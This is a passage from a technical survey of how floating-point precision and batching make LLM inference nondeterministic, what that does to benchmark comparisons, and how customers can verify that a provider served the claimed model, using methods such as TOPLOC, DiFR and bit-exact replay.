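In fp32, R1-Qwen wrote the same answers to all the AIME problems in every configuration, but 24% of its answers to the hard programming problems differed somewhere. For MATH500, the share is 2.2% in the paper's main text and 5.8% in its detailed results. These late differences had little effect on scores, and the standard deviation of accuracy in fp32 was at most 0.8 points for every model and benchmark.

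According to Yuan and colleagues, fp32 takes twice as much memory and running time as bf16. They therefore developed LayerCast, which stores the weights of the linear layers in bf16 and converts each weight matrix to fp32 just before using it. All the arithmetic then happens in fp32, but the model uses 34% less memory than in full fp32. The table shows R1-Qwen's accuracy, in percent, in the six configurations with A100 chips.

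| Benchmark | bf16, range | bf16, mean | fp32, range | LayerCast, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7–53.3 | 45.6 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| MATH500 | 85.4–88.6 | 86.7 | 86.6–87.0 | 86.6–86.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 69.8–74.2 | 72.7 | 73.1–73.6 | 73.1–74.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 27.2–32.0 | 28.9 | 30.1–30.6 | 29.6–30.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 5.7–7.3 | 6.2 | 4.9–5.7 | 4.9–5.7 |

LayerCast was about as stable as fp32, but it doesn't guarantee identical results. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, point out that Nvidia's library uses different kernels on different chips, so the fp32 sums still differ in their last digits. They ran seven matrix multiplications through LayerCast's procedure on an A100, an L40S and an H100. None gave identical bits on all three chips. When two chips gave different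 results, 88% to 99% of the numbers differed, but by at most about five millionths of the output's scale.

The paper's system, ReproFuse, uses one fixed order of addition for each matrix shape. It also avoids tensor cores, the chips' fast matrix units, because they round differently from one chip generation to the next. All seven results then matched bit for bit on the three chips. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast because it reads the weights from memory in bf16, whereas LayerCast first writes an fp32 copy and reads that. ReproFuse guarantees identical results only for the linear layers, so attention and normalisation could still differ between chips.

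### Evidence from newer models

Yuan and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, all released by early 2025. Later work finds the same effect in newer models but gives less information about how large it is. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) sent one prompt to Qwen3-8B in five batch contexts. With eight identical prompts in the batch, the greedy output diverged from the single-prompt output at the 58th token, while batches of 32 and 128 matched it. The paper presents this as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does.

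*Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of diffusion models also depends on the type of GPU, even when the decoding method and settings are identical. It attributes the differences to rounding.

Cooper and colleagues found that apparent hardware differences can come from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different chips, in comparisons that otherwise showed no differences. The researchers now use a fixed date.

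### One changed answer is worth 3.3 points

Each question on a 30-question test is worth 3.3 percentage points. In the six A100 configurations, R1-Qwen solved 14, 14, 11, 13, 16 and 14 AIME problems in bf16. If a developer retrained the model and it solved 16 problems instead of 14 in a single run, its score would rise by 6.7 points, but the old model also solved 16 in one configuration.

Repeated runs can show how large a gain to expect from rounding alone. The six scores have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 7.7 points. A gain would have to be larger than about 15 points, or nearly five problems, to exceed two standard deviations. Averaging ten runs of each model lowers this threshold to about 5 points.

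The repeated runs have to vary whatever may vary in practice. Ten greedy runs with the same batches on the same chip may all give the same score, which would make the result look exact without making it more accurate. The alternative is to hold the setting constant, as *The Silent Hyperparameter* does by processing one request at a time so that batching can't cause the differences it finds between serving programs.

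A paired comparison looks at how both models did on each question. Suppose both models solve 12 of the 30 problems, only the new one solves four others, and only the old one solves two. The new model leads 16 to 14, but the only evidence that it is better is how the six disagreements split. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least as uneven as four to two would occur 69% of the time. A six to zero split, in either direction, would occur only 3% of the time.

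This test controls for differences in problem difficulty, but it needs a baseline. R1-Qwen solved 11 problems in one configuration and 16 in another, so at least five outcomes changed without any change to the model. If the developer compared the old model with itself in two configurations, they would see that six disagreements are not unusual.

Neither method makes up for a small number of questions. A score of 14 out of 30 has a standard error of 9 percentage points as an estimate of how a model would do on similar problems, and running the test in fp32 doesn't reduce that. A reproducible score can also be a poor guide to what a model usually achieves. R1-Qwen scored 43.3% on the AIME in all 12 fp32 configurations, but averaged about 54% when it sampled 64 answers per problem at random.

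### Drawing no verdict below the noise floor

Some researchers measure the difference between runs that ought to agree, called the noise floor, and treat any smaller difference as no result. The number of questions sets a separate limit, the minimum detectable effect. For a paired comparison, a standard approximation is

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 √(d/n)

Here n is the number of questions and d is the share of them that only one of the two systems gets right. The factor 2.8 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If d is 20%, the smallest detectable difference is 23 points with 30 questions, 10 points with 160 and 4 points with 1,000.

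In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) tests whether Llama-3.1-8B can answer questions from stored key-value caches, or from smaller trained versions of them called cartridges. Shepard reports measured instrument noise and uses a minimum detectable effect throughout. Decoding was deterministic, so repeating a run would have added no information. Shepard instead replicated results on new questions.

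The trained cartridge turned 195 of 1,000 answers from wrong to right and 90 from right to wrong, a net gain of 10.5 points. With 285 changed outcomes, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 4.7 points if the answers are independent, so the gain is clearly detectable. When Shepard compared ways of updating a cartridge, however, the questions could reveal only gaps of ten points or more. Shepard therefore concluded only that a method using less compute matched one using more to within that margin, not that the two were equally good.

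In another close result, combining eight cartridges lowered accuracy by 26.25 points, and removing duplicate start-of-text markers recovered 13.75 of them. Shepard notes that this exceeds the threshold of half by exactly one of the 160 questions. Two training methods both gave an accuracy of 37.5% with eight cartridges, compared with 32.5% without any stored memory. Shepard declined to rank the methods because neither was measurably better than having no memory.

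### The Claude faults of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults. One, a routing error, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% at its peak. Another, a faulty setting on the TPU servers, occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

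The third fault involved both precision and batch size. Claude uses top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens before each draw. The model computed its probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processors work natively in fp32, so the compiler converted some operations to fp32 for speed. Different operations could then rank different tokens as the most likely, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped.

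Suppose one operation computes the highest probability as 0.701 and sets that as the cutoff, while another uses the bf16 version of the same number, 0.699. The top token then falls below the cutoff and is rejected. Unlike an ordinary rounding flip, this fault could remove a token with a large lead.

Engineers added a workaround for dropped tokens in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, believing that they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the k most likely tokens and should make mistakes only among the least likely of them. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and left out the most likely tokens. The same prompt could succeed in one request and fail in the next. The outcome also depended on which operations ran before and after approximate top-k, and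 on whether debugging tools were on.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation and moved more of the calculation to fp32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic says its benchmarks and safety evaluations weren't sensitive enough to catch the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

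Averaging would also have hidden much of the damage. If misrouted requests got a wrong answer 10 percentage points more often than usual, the overall score would fall by 0.08 points with 0.8% of requests affected and by 1.6 points with 16% affected. On MATH500, scores from single bf16 runs of R1-Qwen had a standard deviation of about one point from rounding alone.

Likelihood scoring couldn't have revealed the top-k bug, since it uses the probabilities directly and never selects a token. A generation test could also have missed it if it used a batch size at which the operation worked.

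Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on its production systems. InfoQ quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check a single operation. A unit test comparing the approximate top-k with an exact one at many batch sizes would be far more direct than a benchmark, but it might still have passed because this bug depended on the surrounding operations.

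Answers can also get worse for reasons other than faulty arithmetic. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces later complaints to three product changes, including a new default for how much the model reasons and a caching change that dropped the model's earlier reasoning.

### Is the variation just sampling noise?

Ordinary rounding differences are probably harmless to a benchmark average. R1-Qwen's bf16 scores scatter around its fp32 scores without a consistent direction, and moving a greedy test to another configuration adds roughly as much noise as drawing a new random answer. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem, the average score had a standard deviation across the six A100 configurations of 1.7 points in bf16 and 1.2 in fp32. With one answer per problem, these would be about four times as large, or 7 and 5 points. Greedy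 decoding in bf16 had a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the spread in the sampled scores to limited precision. But after one token changes, the rest of the answer is effectively a new random draw, so the spread also includes ordinary sampling variation. With 64 answers per problem, the spread was smaller in bf16 (0.4 points) than in fp32 (0.7), which they attribute to the small number of problems. Rounding probably has little effect on scores averaged over many sampled answers.

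The differences may matter even less for conclusions that don't rest on exact scores. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports small shifts in its models' internal vectors between GPU types. It argues that these shifts don't affect its qualitative conclusions, which rest on relative comparisons. One check reproduced a model's baseline scores exactly in all four subject areas.

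The opposing view is that a test result holds only for the configuration in which it was run. If a decision depended on scoring at least 50% on the AIME, R1-Qwen would have passed in one of the six A100 configurations and failed in five. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites evidence that differences due to batching are large enough to invalidate a benchmark protocol. It studies fine-tuning models to have larger margins, so that fewer tokens flip. This may help a developer who wants a more stable product, but fine-tuning changes the model, so it doesn't make a test of the original model more reliable.

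A configuration can also have a consistent effect that averaging doesn't remove. A bf16 recurrent state lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by about 15 points, and the Claude faults made answers worse. Providers may serve the same model at several precisions under one name. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) fixes the provider and precision because a switch halfway through a study would look like an effect of the experiment. *SyntaxBench* (2026) plans to publish the GPU model, software version and weight compression used in each run.

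Taken literally, though, the stricter view would make it impossible to test a live service, because its batch size changes constantly. It is more practical to test the range of configurations that users will encounter and compare the average score for each. Rounding noise alone should leave these averages about equal, while a fault like the top-k bug would lower the scores at particular batch sizes. Pooling all the results would hide such a fault if those batch sizes were rare.

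## Checking a provider's output by recomputing it in parallel

A benchmark can show that a service gives good answers on average, but not that a particular answer came from the model the customer paid for. A provider can save money by serving a smaller model, or the right one with compressed weights. Anyone with the claimed model's weights can check an answer by recomputing it. The provider generates the answer token by token (decode), but the checker processes the prompt and finished answer in parallel (prefill) and compares the result with what the provider returned.

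Recomputing an answer in parallel takes far less time than generating it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put prefill throughput at three to five times that of decode. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times as fast as generation.

Prefill and decode round differently, so even an honest provider's output may not match the recomputation exactly. A checker can't rely on generating the answer again and comparing the texts. Across six models, Du and colleagues found that 49% to 100% of greedy answers changed between bf16 and fp16, so an audit copy in the wrong format may fail to reproduce a logged answer. Running the logged answer through the model in parallel avoids this problem, but a checker who guesses how far the logits may differ can still wrongly accuse an honest provider. *Does the Mixer Matter?*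 (2026) tested five small models against tolerances set in advance for bf16. Every prefill comparison matched exactly, but each model failed at least one token-by-token comparison. Another model, which uses Kimi Delta Attention, passed 44 of 70 comparisons.

A checker can deal with this by reproducing the provider's rounding exactly, or by measuring how much honest runs differ and allowing for that.

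### Matching every bit

Cankaya (2026) shows in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that a checker can often reproduce the results of ordinary serving software bit for bit, without the batch-invariant kernels that deterministic servers use. The checker must know how the provider ran the model. Cankaya repeated prefill and decode runs in unmodified vLLM and Transformers, mostly on texts of about 10,000 tokens, changing one condition at a time.

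| Condition | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|
| Type of chip | Two versions of the A100 gave identical results, as did the H100 and H200. The A100, H100 and L40S all differed from one another. |
| Software | On the A100, moving from version 12.8 of Nvidia's CUDA software to 12.9 changed nothing. Moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed internal vectors by 1% to 5%. |
| Number format | This had the largest effect, and the kernel for compressed weights also had to match. |
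| Division across GPUs | Putting different layers on different GPUs changed nothing. If the GPUs split each layer between them, their number had to match. |
| Batch size | The effect depended on the length of the text. |

In prefill, a matrix multiplication has one row for each token in the batch, while in decode it has one row for each text. Adding a second text of 5,000 tokens therefore raises the number of rows from 5,000 to 10,000 in prefill, but from one to two in decode. For texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, prefill results did not depend on the batch size, apparently because the software always chose the same kernels. In decode, neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave identical results, but this became rarer as the text grew. The words in the other texts never affected the results.

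One kernel for compressed weights was an exception. Qwen3-8B, compressed to integers with the GPTQ method, gave repeatable results with vLLM's Marlin kernel. With Marlin switched off, vLLM used a kernel with atomic adds instead, and the log-probabilities changed between identical runs. Kimi-K2-Thinking's results also varied, which Cankaya traced to the step that expands its 4-bit weights. Recording the settings can't help in such cases, because atomic adds have no fixed order.

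Cankaya concludes that these programs are deterministic on Nvidia chips unless a kernel uses atomic adds, but that may be too broad. In the *BlockLock* experiments, identical runs with cuDNN's attention kernel produced different texts, and the study didn't establish why.

### The protocol and its cost

Cankaya has in mind an agreement between rival states to restrain AI development. Under such an agreement, a chip owner might try to hide computation by adding unreported texts to a batch, so the audit has to check the batch size as well as the model.

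Under the proposed protocol, the provider records the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model is split across GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. If the server mixes prefill and decode in one pass, the provider also records the length and status of each text. The provider keeps a hash of one late internal vector, such as the last layer's output at the last token. The checker picks records at random, repeats the computation under the recorded conditions and compares the hashes to get a pass or fail.

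The checker doesn't need the same chips as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. Its intermediate results for Qwen3-4B matched those of one Nvidia kernel library in every test. They also matched the standard library's in the final validation, except on a 100-token text on the H100, where that library used a kernel whose workings Nvidia doesn't publish. Each type of chip needs its own model of rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026), which also reproduces GPU arithmetic on a processor, describes a calculation that returns 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100.

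If a share p of the records is false and the checker tests k of them independently, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in 1,000 is false, testing 3,200 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records the provider has. Cankaya's cost estimate assumes 50 batches of 64 texts, with 6,000 tokens per text, and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Recomputing these batches within a day would take about three server processors, or at least 30 including the extra work of imitating a GPU's rounding. Checking 500 batches of 100,000-token texts would take several thousand processors.

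The 96% figure holds only if the 3,200 texts are independent, but they come from just 50 batches, and a false batch size affects every text in its batch. If one batch in 1,000 had a false batch size, testing 50 batches would find one only about 5% of the time.

An exact check loses some of the advantage of parallel recomputation, because a prefill of the same text rounds differently from decode, so the checker has to repeat the decode token by token. When Cankaya tried to infer the decode batch size from a prefill on the same type of chip, the signal was no larger than the background differences. Replaying in the same mode on another type of chip revealed a different attention program or compression format, but not a different batch size. The emulator's reported tests all processed whole sequences at once, so they don't show that it can reproduce decode.

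### What TOPLOC records

Tolerance-based methods accept small differences, so the checker can use a fast prefill. In TOPLOC, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's last internal layer after every 32 tokens. The fingerprint contains the 128 largest values and their positions, packed into 258 bytes, or about eight bytes per token. The checker prefills the text and compares its values with the saved ones. Rounding may change the last digits of a large value, but another model would usually have different values in different positions.

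TOPLOC uses the same limits for every model. At most 38 of the 128 values may have a different exponent. Where the exponents match, the remaining digits may differ by a mean of at most 10 units and a median of at most 8. Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes of model, prompt or precision in their tests. These results don't extend to 8-bit arithmetic, compressed caches, speculative decoding or lightly fine-tuned models, which the tests either left out or showed to be difficult. Karvonen and colleagues say a single fixed threshold fails to detect minor changes such as compressed weights.

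Prime Intellect, which developed TOPLOC, has since used a second version to check work from more than 1,250 contributed GPUs. In the INTELLECT-2 system, contributors don't know which of their answers the checker will test. They earn rewards for valid work and lose them for invalid work, so they have a reason to be honest every time.

Other systems check smaller parts of the computation. *TAO* (2025) gives each operation in the network its own tolerance, so that a dispute can be narrowed to one operation. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the internal vectors entering and leaving each block of layers, and the customer recomputes only a selected block.

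### Using the random seed as evidence

Karvonen and colleagues developed two methods. Token-DiFR needs only the text and the random seed that the provider used for sampling. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. A checker who knows the seed can generate the same random numbers, so sampling becomes almost as predictable as greedy decoding. Each token's score is

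score = highest total − total of the token the provider returned

Suppose the checker's totals are 12.40 for "cat", 12.35 for "dog" and 9.40 for "fish". If the provider returned "cat", the score is 0. A score of 0.05 for "dog" could easily come from rounding, but a score of 3.00 for "fish" is suspicious. The checker caps very large scores and averages the scores over many tokens.

The seed makes cheating harder. A simpler check, without the seed, would average the log-probabilities of the returned tokens, but a provider running a 4-bit model can make its sampling slightly less random until that average matches the original model's. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler check detected the 4-bit model little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected it.

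Activation-DiFR, like TOPLOC, compares internal vectors. The provider and the checker each compress their vectors by multiplying them by the same random matrix, and the checker measures the distance between the two results. This gives some evidence at every position, even where both would choose the same token.

Both methods set their threshold by running the approved model on trusted hardware and measuring how much honest runs differ. The table compares them with TOPLOC. The DiFR figures are for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models tested, with false alarms limited to 1%.

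| | TOPLOC | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's record | 128 largest internal values | text and seed | compressed internal vectors |
| Threshold | fixed for all models | measured on honest runs | measured on honest runs |
| Tokens per check | 32 | 1,000 for 4-bit weights; 10,000 for an 8-bit cache | 4 for 4-bit weights; 16 for an 8-bit cache |
| Missed substitutions | none in its developers' tests | almost none at these lengths | almost none at these lengths |

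These tests are not equally difficult, so TOPLOC's clean record doesn't show that it is the most sensitive method. Karvonen and colleagues directly compared TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR fingerprints for detecting an 8-bit cache when the provider used an A100 and the checker used an H200. To reach the same high accuracy, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

### Averaging over more tokens

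A single token is weak evidence of whether a provider is honest. When an honest provider ran Qwen3-30B on an A100, the checker's H200 chose the same token 97% of the time. With 4-bit weights, the match rate was still 93%.

The average Token-DiFR score was 0.02 for the honest provider and 0.05 for the 4-bit model. The standard deviations were 0.25 and 0.26, more than eight times the gap between the averages, so the scores for individual tokens overlap almost completely. But averaging over n independent tokens divides the standard deviation by √n. A checker could therefore compare a provider's average score with a threshold halfway between 0.02 and 0.05, at 0.035, assuming the averages follow a normal distribution.

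| Tokens averaged | Standard deviation of the honest average | Honest provider flagged | 4-bit model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 27% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.005 | 0.05% | 0.08% |

The example illustrates the principle, but its token count is only approximate because the published averages are rounded. The true gap could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04, and halving the gap quadruples the number of tokens needed. Token-DiFR did better in practice, partly because most of the honest set-ups had less noise than this one. A well-chosen cap on extreme scores also reduced the number of tokens needed more than fivefold in some tests.

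Karvonen and colleagues drew the tokens for each check at random from a large pool of answers. Near-ties between candidate tokens cluster in certain texts, so 1,000 tokens from one answer may be weaker evidence than 1,000 tokens from many. Token-DiFR is therefore better for checking a provider's overall service than one short reply.

### Honest differences that averaging can't remove

When the provider ran Qwen3-30B in bf16 with the Transformers library instead of vLLM, the average score was 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights. Testing more tokens would only have made a checker more confident in a false accusation. Karvonen and colleagues left this set-up out of their honest baseline because they considered the difference too large to be numerical noise. They say users can decide whether to accept it. The difference may arise because the two libraries choose different experts, since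 Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model and the two dense models didn't have this problem.

A November 2025 test used greedy decoding to check five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score fell between those of the bf16 model and one with an 8-bit cache, and Silicon Flow's was close to the score of the 8-bit model it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the bf16 reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A failed check shows that something differs from the reference, but not that the provider served a worse model.

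A structural mismatch would cause the same problem. In ParaTTT, prefill and the exact recurrence predict different top tokens at roughly one position in ten. A tolerance wide enough to accept an honest ParaTTT provider might also accept one with compressed weights, so the checker would have to replay the text token by token.

### What a passed check proves

A matching fingerprint shows that the claimed model produces those internal vectors when it reads the text, but not that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write an answer by any method, run the right model over it in parallel (prefill) and submit a perfect fingerprint. They argue that the provider would gain little, because it would still have to run the right model. But they also report that prefill has three to five times the throughput of generating token by token (decode), so writing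 with a small model and computing the fingerprints with the right one could still save money. INTELLECT-2 adds separate checks on the sampling.

Token-DiFR closes most of this gap because the returned tokens must be the ones the claimed model would have sampled with the agreed seed. If they are, it hardly matters how the provider produced them. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that drafting text with a model that needs less compute and confirming every token with the claimed model is legitimate speculative sampling.

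A provider could still hide a message within the tolerance by choosing between nearly tied tokens. Cankaya notes that statistical checks can limit this channel but not eliminate it. Checks that allow a tolerance can also miss faults. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) introduced five kinds of fault into the last stage of a kernel. Its checks missed four of them in all 4,704 trials, even when the fault changed every output number.

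A pass also covers only the requests the checker tested, or the larger group from which it drew them at random. Checking only greedy answers reveals little about the rest, because a provider could use the right model for those and a cheaper one for ordinary sampling. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested speculative decoding, where the checker would also need to know which tokens were accepted drafts and which were replacements.

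### When the weights are secret

Customers of closed models can't recompute the provider's output, because they don't have the weights. They may not see the full prompt or the model's hidden reasoning either. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the provider publish a hash of its model and commit to the logits behind each answer. In random audits, the provider would have to give a cryptographic proof that the hashed model produced those logits.

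Song's system proves randomly chosen parts of the computation without revealing the weights. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on a GPU. With the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Stricter limits require more samples and longer proofs.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security measures for AI services, identifies only one such check that a customer can run alone. This check, model equality testing, compares the distribution of answers from the service with that of answers from the reference weights. With about ten answers per prompt, its median detection rate across various changes to the model was 77.4%. For a closed model, the customer can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change but can't establish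 which model was running before it.
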